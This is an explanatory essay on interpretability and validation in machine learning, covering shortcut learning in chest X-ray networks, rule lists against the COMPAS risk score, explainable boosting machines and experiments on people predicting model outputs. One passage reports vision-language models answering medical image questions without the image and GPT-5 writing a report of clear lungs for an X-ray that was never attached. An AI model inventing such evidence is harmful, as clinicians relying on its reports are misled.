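Training and testing at a single hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. A network could also tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers learned of these differences only afterwards, by looking through the images.

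A network that can be trained to recognise a hospital may not use that ability when detecting pneumonia. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, which differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals (the internal AUC) and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The opposite imbalance gave an internal AUC of 0.849 and an Indiana AUC of 0.683, and milder imbalances gave results in between. These performance scores alone are good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

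### COVID-19 detectors and their cues

When COVID-19 arrived, several groups quickly published networks that seemed to detect it on chest X-rays. Many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. The researcher Joseph Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" (University of Washington, Allen School, 2021), because a network can get every answer right by learning to recognise the source.

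DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as these groups and examined what the networks had learned. Their first dataset combined the NIH X-rays, all negative for COVID-19, with 408 positive images collected from scientific papers and websites. The second, meant to be cleaner, took positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, but still from separate collections. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

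DeGrave and colleagues report that AUC fell from 0.992 on internal images to 0.76 on outside images for networks trained on one dataset. They say these networks lost half their predictive performance, which makes sense if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of guessing. AUC also fell, from 0.995 to 0.70, for networks trained on the other, supposedly cleaner dataset.

A model can do worse on outside data for reasons other than having learned to recognise the hospital. For example, images from scientific papers probably show unusually clear signs of disease, while the Spanish patients counted as positive if a laboratory test said so, even if their lungs looked normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, counting as positive only those Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap in performance remained, and it also remained when they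 used simpler networks.

They then looked for the cues with attribution maps, which score each pixel's influence on the output. Their method gradually blends a COVID-negative image into the image being explained, adds up how much each pixel's change affects the output along the way, and averages the results over many starting images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers, arrows added to images for publication, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not normally use to diagnose COVID-19.

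Attribution maps show where a cue is but not what about it matters. DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network alters images and another is trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones. The first network learned to make negative X-rays look as if they came from the positive collection, and vice versa. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, and cloudiness is a genuine sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. These changes show how the two collections differ, whether or not a detector uses the differences. However, the detectors reliably classified the altered images as the opposite class, so they must have relied on at least some of the altered features.

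The most direct evidence came from editing the X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between the X-rays of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative patient. The network's estimated chance of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects in nearly all of 1,000 trials. The positive patient's estimate fell but stayed above 98%, so the marker was not the only cue. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the estimate, but it stayed below 1%.

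Later researchers have looked for shortcuts in the data before training detectors on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for that lack. The detectors probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the Allen School it was safe to assume that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent".

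### Validation or explanation

The outside tests showed that something was wrong with the COVID-19 detectors, but nobody could tell from an AUC of 0.76 whether the cause was the markers, the patients' posture, the image processing or a difference in the disease itself. The attribution maps and generated images suggested particular causes, and the edited X-rays confirmed that two of them affected the output. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation should be required before such systems are used in clinics.

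Opponents of this requirement point out that medicine has often done without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Persuasive explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved it. Opponents would make a diagnostic system trustworthy by testing it thoroughly for one specified use and allowing only that use. They argue that rejecting a more accurate system because nobody can explain it would mean more missed diagnoses.

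They also interpret the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma differently from Lipton. They think the prediction was correct, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs urgent care, a different task that nobody had tested it on.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and reduced bias that people expect from them in decisions about individual patients, and that their failures could mislead clinicians. It recommends rigorous validation, inside and outside the original hospital, as a more direct way to achieve those goals. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* adds that a rule requiring explanations of opaque models would currently mean relying on after-the-fact explanations, and cautions against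 such a rule.

The usual reply is that validation covers only the changes that someone thought to test. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network might also do well on outside data, but it would miss untreated patients in an emergency department. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones, so some of the 0.76 may also come from shortcuts. Another reply is that doctors have to act on a system's output, and they may provide better care with a slightly less accurate system that they understand.

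The pneumonia studies mostly support the advocates of validation. Zech and colleagues demonstrated the hospital shortcut without explaining any individual prediction, and they describe heatmaps as inexact. CheXNet's published heatmaps looked sensible, but networks of the same design used differences between hospitals when trained on mixed data. Janizek says that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only when people look at many.

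Explanations played a stronger role in the COVID-19 study, as a source of hypotheses. Without the maps, the researchers might not have thought of moving a patient's shoulders. But they also ran 1,000 control edits, which a clinician looking at one patient's heatmap cannot do. The evidence therefore supports using explanations to audit a model before deployment more than it supports showing them to doctors case by case.

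### Medical questions with the image removed

Newer systems can answer without using the X-ray. Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and the wording of a question may reveal the answer. The simplest check is to remove the image and ask again. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) did this with 175 multiple-choice questions that, according to clinicians, could not be answered without the image. Most of the models it tested still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often declined to answer, which is what a doctor would want, but an accuracy score counts a refusal as a failure.

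*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. When the researchers removed the images without telling the models, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer without images. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy mostly fell, so the result of a removal test depends on the wording of the prompt.

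The percentages overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. A model that gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right with the image and 50% by guessing without it counts as keeping 62.5% of its accuracy. Some of the paper's counts also give lower percentages than its averages. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 335 of 1,042 right (32%) without images and 68.8% with them, so it kept less than half of its accuracy.

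In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The multimodal models invented evidence too. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray that was not attached, GPT-5 wrote a structured report describing clear lungs. Such explanations are plausible but cannot be faithful, which supports Ghassemi and colleagues' worry that explanations can mislead clinicians.

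One response is to build benchmarks that models cannot answer without the images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, audited six medical datasets and assembled 1,000 questions on which accuracy was 5.21% from the text alone and 12.33% from the answer options alone. They stress that shortcuts in a benchmark do not imply that models never use images. Asadi and colleagues instead deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On the 240 MicroVQA questions that remained, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, down from 61.5%. This is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, probably because the deletion also removed easy questions and questions that the models had guessed correctly. Asadi and colleagues say these scores are useful only for comparing the three models with one another.

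Testing a model without the image may not show how it answers when it has one. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the question and swapped the X-ray. The study used 2,548 yes-or-no questions and eight openly available systems, five of them multimodal. One swap used an X-ray from another patient with the same correct answer, and the other used one from a patient with the opposite answer. A perfect reader would always keep a correct answer after the first swap and change it after the second.

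Three of the five multimodal models used the image to some extent. They changed about half of their correct answers (48–54%) when swapping the image reversed the correct answer, and about a quarter (22–26%) when it did not. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about 14–15% in both cases, so its changes did not depend on whether the correct answer had reversed. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Qwen3-VL-32B was among the three that responded to the swaps, but it kept 64% of its correct answers with no image, so removing the image would not have been enough to show that the model used it.

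Ordinary scores can hide even LLaVA-Med-7B's behaviour. The answer was yes for 1,102 of the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, so answering yes every time gives a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75. On a block of 452 questions where every finding was present, always answering yes gives a perfect F1. A text-only model scored 91.8% on that block, more than any of the multimodal models that used the image. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positive cases and accuracy on negative cases, is better here because any constant answer gets 50%. On the questions that needed the image, the best multimodal model scored 63.4% and the text-only model scored 53.0%.

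Lotfinia and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on the right part of the image. Blacking out the area that a radiologist had marked changed 18–34% of the correct answers of the three models that used the image. Blacking out an equal area elsewhere, usually in the mirror-image position, changed 10–15%. The marked area mattered more, but most correct answers did not change when it was hidden. Two radiologists and the systems also read the same 200 cases, half with the finding and half without. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. This reversed the ranking on ReXVQA, where a model that had never seen an X-ray came first.

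## A three-rule list against a commercial risk score

The X-ray networks were hard to explain partly because nobody can follow millions of learned numbers. Another approach is to use a model small enough to read in full and treat its size as a measure of explainability. A well-known test of this idea compared a three-rule list with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use for bail and parole decisions.

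### The score and the list

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The company that sells it, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the formula secret. The score requires answers to more than 130 questions, including how often the person has barely enough money to get by and whether a parent ever went to jail or prison. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, based on its analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida.

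Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used ProPublica's data to find out whether a transparent model could predict as well. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), learned the following list, which predicts whether a person will face a new criminal charge within two years:

- If the person is 18–20 years old and male, predict yes.
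- Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

A 22-year-old man with two prior offences is too old for the first rule, but the second applies, so the prediction is yes and the remaining lines don't matter. If he had only one prior offence, or were 24, he would reach the last line and get a no. Anyone can therefore work out both the prediction and what would have changed it. Questionable results are just as easy to find. For example, the prediction is yes for a 19-year-old man with no record and no for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences.

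The data covered 6,907 people, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. Angelino and colleagues split the data into ten parts. For each part, they learned a list from the other nine and tested it on that one. The resulting lists differed slightly from the one above, mainly in their age bands, and some had a fourth rule. The lists averaged 66.5% accuracy, and COMPAS averaged 66.0% when a score of 5 or more counted as a yes. The accuracy of each varied by almost two points between parts, so the half-point difference means little. Eight other learning algorithms, including random forests (which combine many decision trees), did not differ significantly from the lists or from each other.

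The task may need fewer than three inputs. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, report that a linear formula using only age and prior convictions performed nearly as well as COMPAS. When Angelino and colleagues restricted CORELS to the same two inputs, it produced a two-rule list that was also about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts yes for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Dressel and Farid also found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but they conclude that statistical algorithms can outperform people.

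None of these models is very good, since always answering no would have been right for 54% of the people. The comparison also somewhat favours CORELS, which learned from Broward County's own records, whereas experts designed COMPAS from surveys. Reducing COMPAS's ten-point score to yes or no also discards some of its information. Angelino and colleagues tested the lists only on other people from the same county, and such a test can be a poor predictor of performance elsewhere, as it was for the pneumonia networks.

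The list did help with the dispute about race. Both COMPAS and the lists wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. In the lists, the cause can only be age, sex or prior offences. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more prior offences, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6. When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race as well, none of the best lists included it. They argue that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can read the model, but they do not claim that the lists are fair.

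### Counting size and trading it against errors

The size of the list above depends on what we count. It has three rules, or five separate conditions. It has four leaves if we draw it as a decision tree that tests one rule at a time, where a leaf is an end point at which the tree gives an answer. For a linear formula, we usually count the non-zero coefficients, which gives the number of inputs that affect the result.

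These counts do not always match how much work it takes to use a model. Dressel and Farid's formula has only two inputs, but Angelino and colleagues point out that using it takes multiplication and addition, and probably a calculator. The rule list needs no arithmetic. Scoring systems, which are common in medicine, fall in between. A machine learning algorithm produced one for reoffending that adds or subtracts one point for each of five facts about a person's age and arrests, then converts the total into a risk.

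Counting the inputs also helps estimate clerical errors. If clerks get 1% of the answers wrong, about 73% of 130-question surveys will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three questions.

CORELS builds size into the quantity it minimises:

R(d) = ℓ(d) + λK

Here d is a rule list, ℓ(d) is the share of training cases it gets wrong, K is its number of rules (leaving out the final default), and λ is the penalty for each rule. Angelino and colleagues set λ at 0.005 for the lists they compared with COMPAS. Suppose a three-rule list gets 33.5% of the cases wrong. Its total is 0.335 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.350. A four-rule list with 33.2% errors has a total of 0.352, so CORELS would reject it even though it makes fewer mistakes. To lower the total, a fourth rule has to reduce the error rate by more than half a percentage point, or about 31 mistakes among the 6,217 people in each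 training set.

Finding the best list is difficult because the order of the rules matters. CORELS had about 122 possible conditions to choose from, which can form about 25 billion lists of five rules. It builds lists from the top down, and later rules cannot correct the mistakes of earlier ones. The errors made by the first few rules, plus the penalty for those rules, are therefore a minimum for the total of every list that begins with them. If this minimum is no lower than the total of the best list found so far, CORELS discards all those lists at once. On the Florida data, it typically found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to prove that no other list was better.

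The proof applies only to the training data, the chosen conditions and the chosen λ. Within those limits, it helps tell whether a disappointing result comes from a poor search or from the lack of any good short list. But λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list, and nobody derived its value from what people can understand. In a second experiment, which predicted whether police in New York would find a weapon on someone they had stopped, the best list had two rules when λ was 0.04 and six to ten when it was 0.0025.

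### The case for models that need no explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who worked on CORELS, argues that the justice system and medicine should use models of this kind wherever possible. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to the usual alternative of keeping an opaque model and explaining it with a simpler stand-in. A stand-in that matched the opaque model perfectly would make the opaque one unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user does not know which.

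A stand-in can agree closely with the original model and still be unfaithful to it, as with the lung and mark models. Rudin thinks ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model can use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS does not use it.

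Rudin also thinks an opaque model is hard to combine with facts it leaves out. The COMPAS score for reoffending does not depend on the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. Judges reading the three-rule list could see that it leaves out the charge.

Rudin disputes the usual defence of opaque models by calling it a myth that they must be more accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. The team could interpret the results, which let it correct the data and improve its predictions by more than 1%. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards, but an interpretable model performed just as well and won a prize.

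Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies would find it harder to profit from them.

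COMPAS is a somewhat awkward example for the general argument because, according to Rudin, its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison with CORELS is therefore mostly evidence against secrecy and unnecessary inputs. It shows less about whether short rules can replace a model that really is too complex to follow.

### Many models with nearly the same score

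Rudin's more general reason to expect accurate simple models is the Rashomon set. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events, and the statistician Leo Breiman applied it to statistical models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the set as all models whose error on the training data falls below a chosen threshold. If f* is the best model, L is the error and ε is the tolerance, the set contains every model f for which

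L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which such a model provably exists, so researchers could know that it exists before searching for it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. When outcomes are partly unpredictable, complicated models tend to fit random variation in the data, so researchers have to restrict themselves to simpler models. A larger fraction of those perform about equally well.

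A rough way to check for a large set without listing its members is to try many different algorithms and see whether they score about the same. They do on the Florida data, and reoffending is noisy. But the check is only a correlation, and it does not guarantee that a simple model exists or that anyone can find it.

A large Rashomon set also limits what an explanation can establish. The three-rule and two-rule lists are both about as accurate as COMPAS, but they give opposite predictions for both the 19-year-old man with no record and the 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. Each list is a completely faithful account of its own prediction, but neither gives the man a reason for the court to use the list that counts against him. Rudin sees this variety of models as an advantage, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them.

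### How readable models exposed the asthma pattern

The pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death is the standard example of a problem that people found by reading a model. Caruana (2017) describes a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model on the same patients, including a neural network and a system that learned rules. One learned rule was that asthma lowers the risk. Nobody could read the neural network, but it had probably learned the same pattern from the same data. Caruana worried more that it might have learned other harmful patterns that the rules did not reveal.

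It probably had. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues published a study of the same problem with a generalized additive model. Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart disease) + …

The log-odds are a rescaled probability, b is a constant, and each f is a function that the model learns from the data. Because the contributions are separate, a doctor can look at each one as a graph or a number. The contributions from asthma, chest pain and heart disease were all negative. Patients with these conditions tend to get prompt and intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains that the rule-based system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed the patterns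 for those two conditions.

As with asthma, performance scores could not have revealed these patterns. People can also correct such a pattern in an additive model by editing the relevant function. According to the talk's summary, these models are about as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems.

This case complicates using size to measure explainability. The additive model's readable term for each input exposed two problems that the rule-based system had missed. A very short model is easy to check, but it reveals little about the data or what a larger model trained on that data may have learned.

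### The cost in accuracy on tables

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are a popular modern version of the additive model. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they learn the function for each input from boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct some of the remaining error. In an ordinary boosted-tree model, such as XGBoost, the trees can combine inputs freely, and the model is much harder to read. The difference in performance between an EBM and XGBoost is therefore a fair estimate of how much the additive form reduces performance.

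Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark that makes this comparison possible. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. For most models, they tested 200 random settings. The EBM's developers supplied the ranges for its settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its results. The leaderboard ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

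A second measure, improvability, is easier to interpret. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines it as how much lower the best model's error on a dataset is than the given model's, as a percentage, averaged over all datasets. A lower number is better. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the results as of November 2026. The last column here is calculated from the Elo ratings.

| Model | Elo | Improvability | Expected to beat the EBM on |
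|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 99% of datasets |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 3.3% | 99% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 18.1% | 66% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21.2% | – |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,138 | 23.4% | 38% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 34.6% | 17% |

The EBM is only slightly behind XGBoost and is ahead of the random forest, so until recently the evidence mostly supported Rudin. The best models are now tabular foundation models, large networks that have already trained on many tables and can make predictions for a new one without further training. They perform much better than both the EBM and XGBoost. If error is the distance from a perfect AUC of 1.0, a 21% reduction in error would raise an EBM's AUC from 0.90 to about 0.92.

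XGBoost's lead over the EBM also depends on the task. On the 38 classification datasets, the lead is 72 points, enough to win about 60% of the time. On the 13 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity, it is 317 points, enough to win about 86% of the time. The regression ratings are less certain because there are so few datasets.

These averages include tasks on which interpretable models do as well as opaque ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with nine other models. In one comparison, the EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, and the foundation model TabICL scored 0.8440. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor. Health surveys are noisy, so this result fits the Rashomon argument. *Investigating the Duality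 of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews an older comparison on 16 drug-research tasks, in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate than interpretable models, but by a limited margin.

Rudin would probably object that a benchmark with fixed tables leaves out the main benefit of a readable model, which is helping people find and fix problems in the data. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that improving the inputs, which they did not try, could change the ranking. Their test cases also come from the same source as the training cases, so a model that exploits a shortcut gets full credit for it. Still, a 21% reduction in error could matter a great deal in a clinic, and the claim that opaque models offer no advantage on tables is no longer accurate.

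The benchmark also does not measure how much predictive performance very short models lose, since it has no equivalent of the three-rule list. Billa et al. compared sparse decision trees, EBMs and other interpretable models on 216 datasets. On classification, the F1 scores of most methods overlapped heavily, with EBMs slightly ahead. On regression, EBMs and a method that searches for compact formulas clearly outperformed single trees and linear models. Methods designed to keep models small also took much longer to train. Billa et al. did not test opaque models, so these results only compare interpretable models with each other.

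### Where size stops being a useful measure

Billa et al. limited ordinary decision trees to six levels because deeper ones can have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Even a six-level tree can have 64 leaves. In a rule list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones do not, so a reader has to keep track of 49 rules to understand the fiftieth. A count of rules at least reflects how much a reader has to track, but only experiments with people can establish whether shorter models help them in practice.

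Engineered inputs are harder to deal with because counting rules misses the complexity inside them. A judge can understand "more than three prior offences", but a rule based on a weighted combination of 40 survey answers would also count as one rule. Lipton's objection to linear models with heavily engineered inputs applies here too. The *Duality* review also describes a study of real policy problems that found interpretable models had no inherent advantage in explainability.

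The details of a readable model can still be unreliable. Fang and colleagues note that estimating the uncertainty in an EBM's curves takes heavy computation, which makes it hard to know which inputs matter. A doctor could easily find a medical reason for a bump that is only noise.

Images and text pose the most serious difficulty. Rudin concedes that using few inputs is not a sensible goal when the inputs are pixels, since one pixel means nothing by itself. She proposes networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images, such as a bird's head with the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities to reach an answer. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But a deep network still computes the similarity, so people can see which parts matched without knowing why.

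Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, apply a similar approach to the foundation models that perform best on tabular data. They replace the last layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of the correct answers for training cases. They use the perplexity of the weights to measure how many cases a person would have to inspect. If the weight is spread equally over ten cases, the perplexity is 10. On 55 datasets, the altered models performed about as well as existing foundation models. This measures the size of a model with no readable rules, but only at the last step. The network that sets the weights is as opaque as before, and measuring size inside a network requires different methods.

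## Asking people to predict a flat-price model

Counting a model's inputs or rules is useful mainly if people understand smaller models better and make better decisions with them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; published 2021) tested this with about 3,800 people who priced New York flats with a model's help. People predicted the model's output best when it had two inputs and they could see how it used them. But this model did not help them price flats better, and seeing how a model worked often made them worse at correcting its largest mistakes.

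### The pricing task

The flats were on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Participants saw eight facts about each one, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. The two-input model used only bathrooms and floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-input model used the same numbers and added a weight for each of the other six facts. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices. For the main comparisons, the researchers chose flats that both models priced the same to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

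The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers assigned them at random to five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight inputs, and its weights were either shown or hidden. When the weights were hidden, people could see which inputs the model used but not how much each one counted. The fifth group had no model.

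People with a model first practised on ten flats. For each of twelve new flats, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the sale price themselves. The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the models overpriced them because each bathroom adds $350,000 to the prediction. One of these flats had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million.

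The researchers preregistered three hypotheses, which means they put them on record before running the experiment:

- **Simulation:** people will predict the model's prices best when it has few inputs and visible weights.
- **Following:** on ordinary flats, people will stay closer to the prices of this model than to those of a model with more inputs and hidden weights.
- **Correcting mistakes:** the groups will differ in how well they correct the model's large mistakes on unusual flats.

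The last hypothesis did not specify a direction, but the researchers expected visible weights to help.

### Better predictions of the model, but not of the price

The table gives the average results for the ten ordinary flats.

| Model shown to the group | People | Error in predicting the model | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error in estimating the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
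| Two inputs, weights shown | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights shown | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | 252 | – | – | $331,000 |

The simulation hypothesis was correct, but even the best group missed the model's price by $132,000 on average. They could have worked out the price with a little arithmetic from the formula on the screen. Showing the weights of the eight-input model did not help people predict its prices, which supports Lipton's warning that linear formulas are not always easy to follow.

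Contrary to the hypothesis, the group that saw two weights followed the model no more closely than the group with eight hidden weights. Following it more closely would have made their predictions more accurate, since the two-input model's average error on these flats, calculated from the prices in the paper's appendix, was about $178,000, lower than any group's.

On the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. The group with two visible weights estimated $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model. The other three groups with a model averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. The researchers invented this flat, so it had no sale price, but people without a model valued it lower.

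The two-bathroom flat was real and had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model valued it at about $1.2 million. People who saw the model's weights made larger errors in predicting the flat's price than people who had the model but didn't see its weights. People with no model made the smallest errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The results were very similar. An inaccurate explanation might cause such results with a heatmap, but it cannot be the cause here because the visible weights were the model's actual formula.

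### Why visible workings might hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, in which the numbers on the screen distract people from the flat's odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. People who could predict the model well had just guessed a high price for the unusual flat. People who couldn't see the model's weights seem to have assumed that it would allow for the layout, so they guessed lower and had a lower anchor.

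A third experiment, with 999 people, changed the order. Participants first priced every flat on their own, then saw the model and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who raises an estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a model predict $1.5 million has a weight of advice of 0.4. Once again, people did not follow the model with two visible weights significantly more than the one with eight hidden weights. But this time, visible weights did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. They may have noticed the odd layouts while making their first estimates, and they were now anchored to those estimates.

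The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation on 800 people, using only the two-input model. Participants no longer had to guess the model's price, so they could not anchor on that guess. Half saw a warning that the unusual flats had a strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the average estimate for the three-bathroom flat was $1.43 million with visible weights and $1.32 million with hidden ones. With the warning, it was $1.27 million whether the weights were visible or hidden.

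This experiment shows that the effect does not depend on people anchoring on their own guess of the model's price. It is weaker evidence that overload causes the effect, because the warning told people what was odd about the flat and might have closed the gap whatever the cause. Overload also does not easily explain why, in the first experiment, the people who stayed closest to the model's mistake had seen two weights rather than eight. They may have found a price more convincing when they could see where it came from. The researchers did not record how participants reasoned, so the experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

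The same weights were very useful to the researchers, who designed the invented flat after seeing how much an extra bathroom raised the model's predicted price. Showing a model's workings may therefore help someone looking for its weaknesses more than someone deciding a single case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first and hiding the workings until someone requests them. They had not yet tested whether all of this works in practice.

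### Simulatability as a score

The flat experiments measured simulatability as an error in dollars. For a model that sorts cases into classes, the score can be a difference between two percentages:

simulatability score = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Accuracy here means agreement with the model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. Subtracting the accuracy people reach without the explanation matters because they can often predict a model fairly well from examples alone.

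In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured this score with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In another test, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted the model's output for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one.

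The clearest improvement came from LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour around one case with a simple linear formula. Across both tests of the income model, students' average accuracy without explanations was 70.74%, and LIME raised it by 11.25 points. For a student starting at that average, this would mean about 26 correct predictions out of 32 instead of about 23. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 20 points, so the true benefit could be small.

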